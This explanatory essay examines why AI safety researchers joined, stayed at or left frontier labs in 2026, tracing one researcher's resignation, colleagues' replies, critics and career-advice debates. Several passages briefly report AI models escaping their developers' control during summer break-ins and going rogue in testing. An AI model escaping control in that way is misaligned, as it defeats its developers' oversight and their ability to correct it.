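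Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety rules. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stressed that he considered the labs' safety work real but inadequate given the pressure on it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he expected the race to push it that way: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was therefore judging the decision to race at all, and a colleague could accept every fact in the post but reject that judgment.

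At the end he asked researchers at the labs to imagine what the next few years would feel like, and to consider whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Like Jan Leike in 2024, he did not tell colleagues to quit. A researcher who pressed a manager for a slower schedule would have done what he asked, so counting later resignations would miss much of the effect he wanted.

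Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Forgoing the shares made his post a costly signal, though a partial one, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares give little reason to doubt him, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, and a ban on improving models would presumably have reduced the value of both companies.

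### What his colleagues had told him

Coxon told *TIME* that he had discussed his decision beforehand with "many" colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried serious risks. They stayed in their jobs out of a kind of fatalism. He described "this atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Some had begun to call the present "crunchtime" or the "endgame", according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage that Revkin quoted.

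Those conversations would have strengthened his belief in the danger, but his colleagues' example would have encouraged him to stay. He left anyway, so evidently either their agreement about the risk mattered more to him than their staying, or he had largely decided before he asked them.

He found OpenAI more guarded. He said people there leaked more, which made it harder for staff to talk candidly or tell what executives really thought. If he is right, OpenAI's employees knew less about one another's fears than Anthropic's did, and a public statement could have told them more. But most of the documented replies came from Anthropic, where he had just been working.

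Coxon gave two reasons, that AI was speeding up and that it was not under control, and did not cite any single breakthrough. Results in mathematics had persuaded him that AI was speeding up. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The Hugging Face attack did much to persuade him that AI was not under control, because it made the escape of an AI system seem like a near prospect instead of science fiction.

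Researchers who left earlier seem to have influenced what Coxon did next. He told *TIME* that the AI Futures Project inspired him and that he hoped to do work "in that vein". Daniel Kokotajlo founded that forecasting group after he left OpenAI in 2024, and showed that a former lab researcher could reach a large audience. This may have made leaving look more worthwhile to Coxon, though he didn't give it as a reason for resigning. Sharma's public warning on leaving Anthropic didn't stop Coxon from joining the company about three months later, around May 2026.

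### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Coxon posted on X just after 5 p.m. in California. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the post 83 minutes later, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted a thread a little over six hours after Coxon. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, also backed what Coxon wrote. The times come from X's post ID numbers, which record when each post went up.

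Hubinger and Marks were worried well before Coxon left. They had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter in July, and people rarely change their minds about human extinction in 83 minutes. Coxon's post gave them an occasion to state their worry more bluntly, and Hubinger's opening words, "Jacob is correct here", show that he was answering it. This change in how bluntly colleagues spoke is the clearest effect that any resignation of 2026 had on them.

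The three agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", but that it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, explained that developers carried on because they faced commercial pressure and feared that "less responsible" competitors would get ahead, Nolan reported. Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align the systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also cited the summer's break-ins. His thread reads as a defence of the factual part of Coxon's post that also gives the reasons for staying.

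Nolan considered the support from current staff new. Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but they had mostly criticised OpenAI rather than Anthropic. When the only critic has just left, a company's defenders can suggest a grudge, but that was much harder once the head of alignment science had agreed under his own name while still employed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport explained that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

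Staff had said alarming things in public before Hubinger did. In the week that Sharma left, *The New Yorker* quoted an Anthropic researcher who often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop". Several people who signed the July letter had been just as blunt about the industry. Dario Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger went further by saying, in support of someone who had quit, that his own employer had no plan. Few people inside Anthropic probably learned much about the risk from this, but they may have learned how openly a senior colleague was willing to describe it.

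Because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a terrible communications blunder or a calculated attempt to sell fear, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic had issued no response to the resignation by the next day. An employee considering speaking out would have noticed that the company had not publicly rebuked Hubinger, but also that millions of strangers might mistake a frank remark for advertising.

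Paul Christiano, who shared Coxon's fears and had once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee that same week, on Wednesday 9 September. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Board appointments take time to arrange, so Coxon can't have prompted this one. But anyone at OpenAI deciding what to do about the danger now had recent examples of both resigning and taking on some of the responsibility for oversight.

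### The people who disagreed

Most of the public criticism came from outside the two companies. The fullest came from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considered complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took other dangers seriously, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of biology.

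He rejected the idea that using AI to do AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence. Models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but poor at others that need intuition or creativity, and people still have to decide how to build models and divide resources. He therefore expected AI to speed up its own development much less than Coxon feared. He conceded that many researchers who disagreed with him had bet on AI early and been right repeatedly, but he didn't think this made their next forecast right.

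Lambert and his friends outside the labs also found that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic worked with "a religious energy", and he thought that working among them would distort anyone's judgment of technical progress. If so, the agreement between Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton is weaker evidence than four independent opinions, because all four had absorbed the same views at the same workplace. This is a good point, though it applies to any experts who work together. Coxon had also spent most of his career at OpenAI, where Pachocki had become similarly alarmed.

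Lambert nevertheless defended Coxon's sincerity against people who tried to discredit him with details about his account and his personal life. He believed that "a substantial group" of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, held similar views.

Others objected to the form of the warning. A commentator in *Fortune* complained that Coxon offered no screenshots or emails and named no leader who had ignored warning signs, so he was more likely to create anxiety than change. The complaint about evidence is fair for the public, but colleagues needed evidence less because they could compare his description with what they saw at work. Coxon had also proposed pacing agreements and possibly a temporary ban. In the *TIME* interview, he asked leading companies to agree, at a minimum, not to accelerate the use of AI to build better AI.

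The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed the post as "sanctimonious doomer posting." Coxon replied that people only had to read what the chief executives had said in public. The Next Web cautioned that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate about something that has never happened. Many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some near zero.

### Why did so many people see it?

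Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, about 16 times as many as Leike's in 2024 and something like 100 times as many as Sharma's letter had in its first 48 hours. (One person can account for several views.)

Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to public anger about data centres, which was absent when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Three separate trackers showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built near them. This anger could explain why people were ready to share bad news about AI companies. It explains less well why they shared a warning about extinction, since their complaints were mainly about electricity bills and the local area. Sharma's letter can't settle the matter, because it appeared just as opinion was turning.

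According to Lambert, earlier warnings had failed to catch on, but the Hugging Face attack and the Navier–Stokes result made people more receptive. These events fit Coxon's post better than data centres do, because they bore directly on whether AI was speeding up and whether anyone could control it.

The wording must have helped too. Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might kill them within a few years, which is easier to understand and far more frightening than Leike's main accusation, that one company was putting products ahead of safety.

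According to Axios, Hubinger's reply supporting Coxon's warning made it "vastly more explosive". The timing is consistent with this, since he posted less than an hour and a half after Coxon, and most of the first day's 90 million views must have come later.

Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspected that he had asked safety groups to help spread the word. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thought there had been some opportunistic coordination with the media, but that nobody involved had expected the result. Such preparation can help a post spread at first, but Hitzig published an essay in *The New York Times* and set off nothing comparable.

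Nobody can say how much each factor contributed from one very large success and a few modest ones, and luck may have played a large part. The summer's events and the support of current staff look like the most important factors, because both were missing when Leike and Sharma left and both relate to what Coxon wrote.

The political reaction may have mattered more to people inside the labs than the number of views did. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders also took up the warning, but he had already proposed a ban on superintelligent models. None of the earlier resignations had produced a similar reaction. A researcher who had stayed silent because speaking seemed pointless now had some reason to reconsider, though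 the senators' statements had not yet changed any law.

### The chief executives and David Robinson

Later in September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the plan. Coxon, who had attacked both companies in front of a vast audience, may have affected the timing, but the companies had already endorsed the July letter and paused some work after the break-ins. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Huamani reported.

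The executives' position also let them agree with a critic while giving up little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described leaders who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and who asked governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everybody. Coxon thought private companies should not be taking the gamble at all. A chief executive who asks for a collective slowdown meets part of that objection while continuing to build.

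Public calls by company heads for a slower pace probably made it easier for staff to argue for one at work. They probably also made it easier to justify staying, because an employee who wanted a slowdown could now believe that the leadership wanted one too.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, did not find that enough. On 3 October, news outlets reported that he had quit and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this approach no longer worked as AI grew more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quoted his description of former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. But he said the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed."

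He proposed that AI companies work like nuclear power stations, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that AI companies did not know how to work like that, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. In the same week it had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

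Coxon objected to the goal of racing to superintelligence, while Robinson objected to how carelessly OpenAI was pursuing it and proposed a better way. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing. Robinson doesn't mention Coxon in Constantin's account, and he had signed Pacing the Frontier in July, so his concern predated Coxon's post by at least six weeks. None of his known statements suggest that Coxon influenced him, though Coxon's success may have encouraged him to publish an essay rather than leave quietly.

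### What followed the post and what it caused

| Event in 2026 | Date | Connection with Coxon's post |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki urges extreme caution | 6 September | None, since he wrote first |
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton agree publicly | From 8 September | Direct replies |
| Christiano joins OpenAI's board | 9 September | Almost certainly none, given the timing |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown and Altman backs it | September | Possibly earlier or stronger because of the post |
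| OpenAI shelves a version of Astra | Around 1 October | None apparent, since the model failed safety tests |
| Robinson explains his resignation | 3 October | None stated |

The summer's break-ins explain more of this list than Coxon does. Marks, Robinson and Coxon himself all cited models that had escaped their developers' control. Pachocki reached his conclusion at another company before Coxon posted anything, as one would expect if people were reacting separately to the same events. The pace of research, which was rising by OpenAI's own figures, was a second shared cause. Without Coxon, senior staff would very likely still have issued warnings that autumn, and Robinson would probably still have left, but Hubinger would probably not have said publicly that week that his employer had no plan.

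As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly named Coxon as a reason for leaving a lab or turning down a job at one. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, and any later departure from the company is harder to attribute to him because it may have been a reaction to the dismissals.

The lack of named followers is weak evidence that he had none. At the attrition rates estimated earlier, between 90 and 140 people would have left Anthropic for any reason in the three months after his post, and very few of them will ever publicly explain why. If he had been the deciding factor for ten of them, outsiders would probably not know. Some of the people he influenced may not have left yet. Anthropic was hiring quickly, and a researcher who joined in August and wanted to leave after reading the post would have had to stay until February 2027 to keep any shares.

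## How does the AI safety community shape decisions to join, stay or leave?

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, shortly before Jacob Coxon did. Over the next three months, he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. On 26 November, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He had already resigned when the conversations took place, but he wrote that they had strengthened the doubts that led him to leave. They may have helped persuade him to speak publicly, although he also said that recent events had compelled him to.

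Many lab researchers belong to a wider AI safety community that includes friends, former colleagues and mentors. These people may view a lab job differently than the researchers' coworkers do.

### A small field with close ties

The community grew largely out of two overlapping groups, effective altruism and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of a career. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where lab staff and their critics argue in the same comment threads. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ben Todd, co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that only 1,000 or 2,000 people worked full-time on the risk of losing control of AI.

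Professional and personal ties overlap in the small field of AI safety. In 2017, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on whether to work at Anthropic.

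Newcomers often enter the field through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. A trainee may therefore learn what a good career looks like from someone who has already chosen a lab. The same contacts can later help the trainee find a job at a nonprofit, so a researcher who leaves a lab doesn't necessarily leave the community. These ties also make it harder to tell whether one researcher influenced another, because people at rival companies may act alike after reading the same forum post or talking to the same friend.

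### What counts as a respectable job

In July 2024, the forum user Raemon argued that the charity 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, accusing the company of manipulation, recklessness and failing to prioritise meaningful safety work (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, 2024). Raemon also thought the charity shouldn't list jobs at Anthropic, but considered that case less clear.

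The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative but kept some of its listings. After the news about OpenAI that spring, the board had limited these to jobs in information security and direct safety work. The manager said that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, since a person could do useful work at an organisation with a bad mission.

Readers may not make that distinction. Someone who finds a job on the board could easily conclude that people they respect would approve of taking it. So the argument was partly about an injunctive norm, though both sides discussed it as a question of which jobs do good.

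Raemon posted without consulting the charity first because private discussion of such matters had proved "more paralyzing than helpful". Another critic complained that staff had removed a single listing after an earlier private objection and another after a later public one. The larger change came only after a scandal known throughout the community. Nobody has published figures on whether fewer people then applied to OpenAI.

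### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours first reviewed lab jobs in June 2023. In a May 2024 version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, it wrote that "many roles" had a high potential for impact, and counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage. The first drawback it listed was that the jobs were hard to get. It also warned that some roles could do substantial harm.

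Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events of the previous year had made the charity 80,000 Hours more concerned about lab jobs. The charity's revised review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), changed "many roles" to "some roles" and now listed the risk of contributing to AI systems that could cause extreme harm as the first drawback. It described influence over a company's culture as a possible bonus, but not a good main reason to take a job.

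Its advice depends heavily on the role. It recommends considering safety research, some governance work, and information security, which includes protecting models from theft. It advises against jobs whose main effect is to make models more powerful or the company more successful, including most jobs in sales, marketing and human resources. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

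80,000 Hours also advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company and not to talk only to people who earn a living from its success. In effect, it tells them to balance their colleagues with a second peer group. It also advises them to be financially and psychologically ready to quit.

80,000 Hours' overall verdict on lab jobs was "it's complicated", and Todd still gave that as his short answer in May 2026. By then, the charity's *What should you do next?* was also telling people already at the labs that they had "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It praised both OpenAI staff who had raised concerns internally and former staff who had left for other work. That July, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explained that rapid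 progress had greatly raised the expected impact of working on AI. The change left fewer jobs on the board for experienced researchers who wanted to leave AI altogether.

The charity drew on three surveys of people it considered experts, all from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 survey of how safety researchers regard lab work. The closest substitute is Qureshi's summary of off-the-record interviews with frontier lab researchers. The researchers acknowledged the risks but kept building AI for reasons that included optimism, a belief that nobody could stop the technology, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass". The interviews can't show how common each motive is.

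### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

A long 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Anthropic's founders of accelerating AI while they worked at OpenAI. Its author pointed out that Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, although some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. In 2020, he and several other future founders published research on how models improve with more data, computing power and size, which drew competitors' attention to the value of building bigger models.

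The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. The post's author replied that Google had not invested heavily until ChatGPT succeeded, and that no Chinese team could have raised the money. On this view, OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, though that figure is a guess about what would have happened without OpenAI. The author also gave the founders' safety research little or no weight and acknowledged that the analysis was unbalanced, so it is not enough to judge whether the founders did more harm than good.

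People who take only safety jobs may also speed up AI development. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and others published a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers widely regard the method as an alignment technique, but it also made language models far more useful and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method may have sped up the field, but still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall. Todd thinks a world where AI developed almost as fast with no safety research would be worse.

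Anthropic staff have argued on the same forums that their work makes AI safer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued that a competitive company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, attract staff by behaving responsibly so that rivals have to improve, and inform the world about what its models can do. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy within about a year of its publication. However, a company that others imitate can also lower standards. Zarkesh criticised Anthropic for later changing its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, according to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on his letter.

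### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, and explained his decision in a long public post. He is a philosopher who had written about how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave.

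Carlsmith wrote that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might play an important role in this. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Coxon said much the same when he resigned ten months later. But Carlsmith did not think that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own, or that people worried about safety should refuse to work there.

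He joined because the job suited his skills and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about. He also thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do useful things, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. The industry looked worse to him without Anthropic, though he noted that a fair comparison would have to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He didn't need to be sure that Anthropic was good for the world, because he thought a person could do good work even at a harmful organisation.

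Carlsmith took seriously the objection that writing better instructions may not help much if the main danger comes from AI systems that ignore them. He also agreed that Anthropic was absorbing a lot of the community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company, and that he would add to this problem by joining.

Before he started, he established that he would need Anthropic's approval for anything he wrote about his work there, but could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that losing his ability to write would be a strong reason to leave.

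Carlsmith published the post partly so that people wouldn't take his new job as an endorsement of everything Anthropic did. Even so, a young researcher who hears only that a prominent critic of the AI race now works at Anthropic may conclude that taking a job there is fine.

Readers asked whether he should accept shares in the company, since he might lose money if he found that Claude was unsafe. He planned to accept them for now. An Anthropic employee in the discussion thought that shares had a tiny effect on their own judgment compared with other pressures, including "my social environment, possession of a stable high-status job" and the appeal of being in the know. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee's comment is only one person's impression, but it suggests that much of the pressure from colleagues would remain even if researchers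 gave up their shares.

### Nate Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks people who fear AI are too timid about saying so. In the 2025 MIRI post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged them, including those who work in AI policy, to state their actual beliefs "loudly and often".

Soares argued that if someone seems ashamed to believe that AI could kill everybody, listeners will tend to treat the belief as shameful, and that they are more likely to respond seriously to a speaker who treats the danger as obvious and serious. He suspected that many people mistake their own discomfort about departing from the consensus for evidence that others would react badly. Men in the Saudi experiment made a similar mistake when they underestimated how many others shared their view.

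A LessWrong moderator who promoted Soares's post admitted to having been too cautious in the past, and said the community's advice to be careful had contributed significantly. This is direct testimony that peers can discourage frankness even when they share the fear. But one reader doubted that many people spoke timidly to officials for the reasons Soares gave. Another agreed that speakers should be confident, but thought it was a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious to people who didn't find it so.

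His advice is hard to test, because people who choose to speak boldly may already be more persuasive or may pick more receptive listeners. The mixed response to Evan Hubinger's blunt post in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter either.

People can speak plainly without resigning, and Carlsmith did so in the post announcing his new job. But some listeners will wonder how much someone can fear a technology they are helping to build.

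### The case for joining or staying

Researchers at Redwood Research have argued that a few careful people could make a large difference at a careless company, using an imagined group of about ten insiders. Todd said that even a small group might achieve a lot, because the first few safety improvements are usually the easiest, and that it could also raise the alarm if something went badly wrong.

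He was much less confident that people could keep this up. He said that most employees who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years, and that those who stay tend to become more like their colleagues. The argument also assumes that the company will let a small group act. OpenAI's Superalignment team was larger than such a group and still couldn't get the computing power it had been promised.

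Access to the newest models is a stronger reason to work at a lab for some kinds of research than for others. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Todd, noted that new kinds of bad behaviour can appear suddenly with a new generation of models, so people who study alignment may need the latest one. He thought researchers could still learn a lot about the internal workings of models from freely available ones. Lab staff can also put their findings into practice more easily. Still, Redwood worked from outside the labs when it helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers.

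The argument that a careful company should lead is harder to check. If the staff of three labs each believe that their own employer is the most responsible, at least two groups must be wrong, and their colleagues will probably reassure them that they are right. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most lab employees are sincere but "selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

Zarkesh described how the belief that the more careful company ought to win can change what a company is willing to do. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. To people who hold this belief, anything that slows the more careful company down seems to make the world less safe. Zarkesh thought the belief also made Anthropic's staff suspicious of safety measures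 at rival labs, because a genuinely careful rival would weaken their reason for racing. 杨 said he realised how much the belief had shaped his own judgment only after he left, because shared biases are hard to see among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues.

New peers may have partly shaped his new view, since he had spent three months talking to people outside the company. He also credited Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as bringing in outside evaluators and delaying training of its next model. So the company will give up some speed for safety, but it is unclear how much it would give up if a rival were about to overtake it.

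Capabilities researchers sometimes argue that one more person makes no difference. An anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours compared a single researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors at a leading machine learning conference in 2021, but few of them were building the largest models. One person on a pretraining team of 100 is 1% of the staff, compared with about 0.017% of the conference's authors. 80,000 Hours also rejects the idea that an equally good replacement is always available, because labs' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent.

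### The case for leaving or refusing

80,000 Hours considers the risk of speeding up dangerous AI a very powerful reason not to work at a frontier lab. This reason is strongest for people who train larger models and weaker for those who secure them or test them for danger. But delay also carries risks. If the global supply of chips keeps growing while research slows, developers might later make a sudden leap, with less time to study each generation of models. People who favour a coordinated pause would reply that governments could restrict chips too.

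A respected safety researcher may also lend credibility to a company that doesn't deserve it. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk, and Raemon's complaint about the job board raised a similar one. How much it matters depends on whether politicians, customers or job applicants trust a company more because of who works there, and nobody seems to have measured this. A researcher can limit the effect by criticising the company in public, but a company that tolerates the criticism may then look even more trustworthy.

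Daniel Kokotajlo raises a more general objection, that a lab takes on a moral debt when it takes risks now and promises to do good later. He had been talking to people at Anthropic since it began, so he was not describing OpenAI alone. As Huxiu explains, a lab gains power by advancing the technology it says is dangerous, and it can count each expansion as preparation for doing that good.

Kokotajlo is right that such a promise is easy to postpone, but that doesn't prove a company will never keep it. The argument would be much weaker against a lab that said in advance when it would stop, and then stopped. Karnofsky's answer shows why this is difficult. Speaking for himself, he said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to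 act or only make them laugh. That is sensible, but employees can't tell from it when the company should keep its promise.

Individuals can set a date or a condition for themselves. Todd suggested that people write down what would make them leave and share it with friends willing to confront them, because standards can slip gradually. Pressure from friends outside the lab can help people keep to their earlier judgment despite the influence of colleagues.

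Todd thinks much of the disagreement over lab jobs comes from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Those who consider alignment hopeless think an indefinite pause is the only option, so they see safety research at a lab as useless or harmful. People who expect to survive but want to improve the odds are much more willing to work there, so friends who trust each other's motives can still make opposite choices.

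### When the most worried people leave

If the most worried employees are also the most likely to quit, the staff who remain will be less worried on average. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 staff are seriously worried about safety. Ten of them leave, and the company hires ten replacements, one of whom is worried. The lab still has 100 staff, but only 11 are worried. If half of the worried staff kept leaving each year, and one in ten replacements was worried, the number would fall to about six the next year and three the year after.

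The AI safety community's advice can affect who replaces researchers who leave. If half of the new recruits were worried about AI, the lab would have 15 worried staff. If everyone who feared AI refused to apply, it would have only ten. The number of worried staff could also return to its previous level if the departures persuaded nine colleagues to share their fears.

Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's safety staff roughly halved in 2024, but we don't know how many replacements the company hired or how worried they were about safety. When a group shrinks, its influence can also fall by a larger proportion than its headcount, because it may no longer have anyone in the meetings where executives make decisions.

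In the example, the lab loses a net nine worried people when ten leave. Leaving does more good than staying only if those ten achieve more from outside than the nine would have from inside. If all ten speak out effectively, each needs to accomplish slightly less than one worried employee could from inside, but if only two speak out, each needs to accomplish four and a half times as much as that employee.

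Resigning publicly can most easily do more good than staying when managers were already ignoring the worried staff, because the company then loses little internal pressure when they go. It also helps if those leaving know something the public doesn't and ask for a specific change that would be embarrassing to refuse. OpenAI's secret exit contracts met both conditions, and the company dropped the terms within days of their exposure. Leike's complaint the same week called for a much broader change in the company's priorities, which was easier to put off.

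Public pressure can influence several labs and the governments that regulate them, while an employee mostly influences one company. But news coverage may fade in weeks, while an employee can keep raising a concern for years. The success of people who leave therefore depends partly on whether they can find work that lets them keep raising their concerns publicly.

### Where leavers go and who pays them

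Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage started nonprofits after leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, runs on donations and grants. Brundage wants his nonprofit, AVERI, to audit how AI companies make decisions, test their models and protect them, so that the companies don't assess their own work. By its public launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million from backers including Coefficient Giving, and staff at frontier AI companies had donated too.

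| Destination | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier lab | Jan Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | The new employer, largely in shares |
| Forecasting | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Donors and grant-makers |
| Auditing | Miles Brundage, AVERI | Donors and grant-makers |
| Government | Jade Leung, from OpenAI to the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers |

There are also jobs for people who don't want to start anything. According to Todd, the research organisation METR said in 2026 that it had about 20 useful projects but enough engineers for only two or three.

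Jobs outside the labs usually pay much less. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Someone who left such a job for a $200,000 post at a nonprofit would give up $350,000 a year, or the full $550,000 if they had no new job. Some employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may also object if a former lab employee still owns shares in the company.

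Much of the money for nonprofit jobs may eventually come from people who stayed at the labs, so a researcher who leaves Anthropic to criticise it could end up living on a grant funded by its shares. Anthropic has promised to match some of the shares that its staff give to charity. According to an employee who has helped colleagues with their plans, fairly early staff can have up to half of their shares matched three to one, while later staff can have up to a quarter matched one to one. An early employee who gave away half of a $10 million holding would send $20 million to charity, including the match. Some of that money will go to other causes, but the amount available for AI safety could still be very large, and it will rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.
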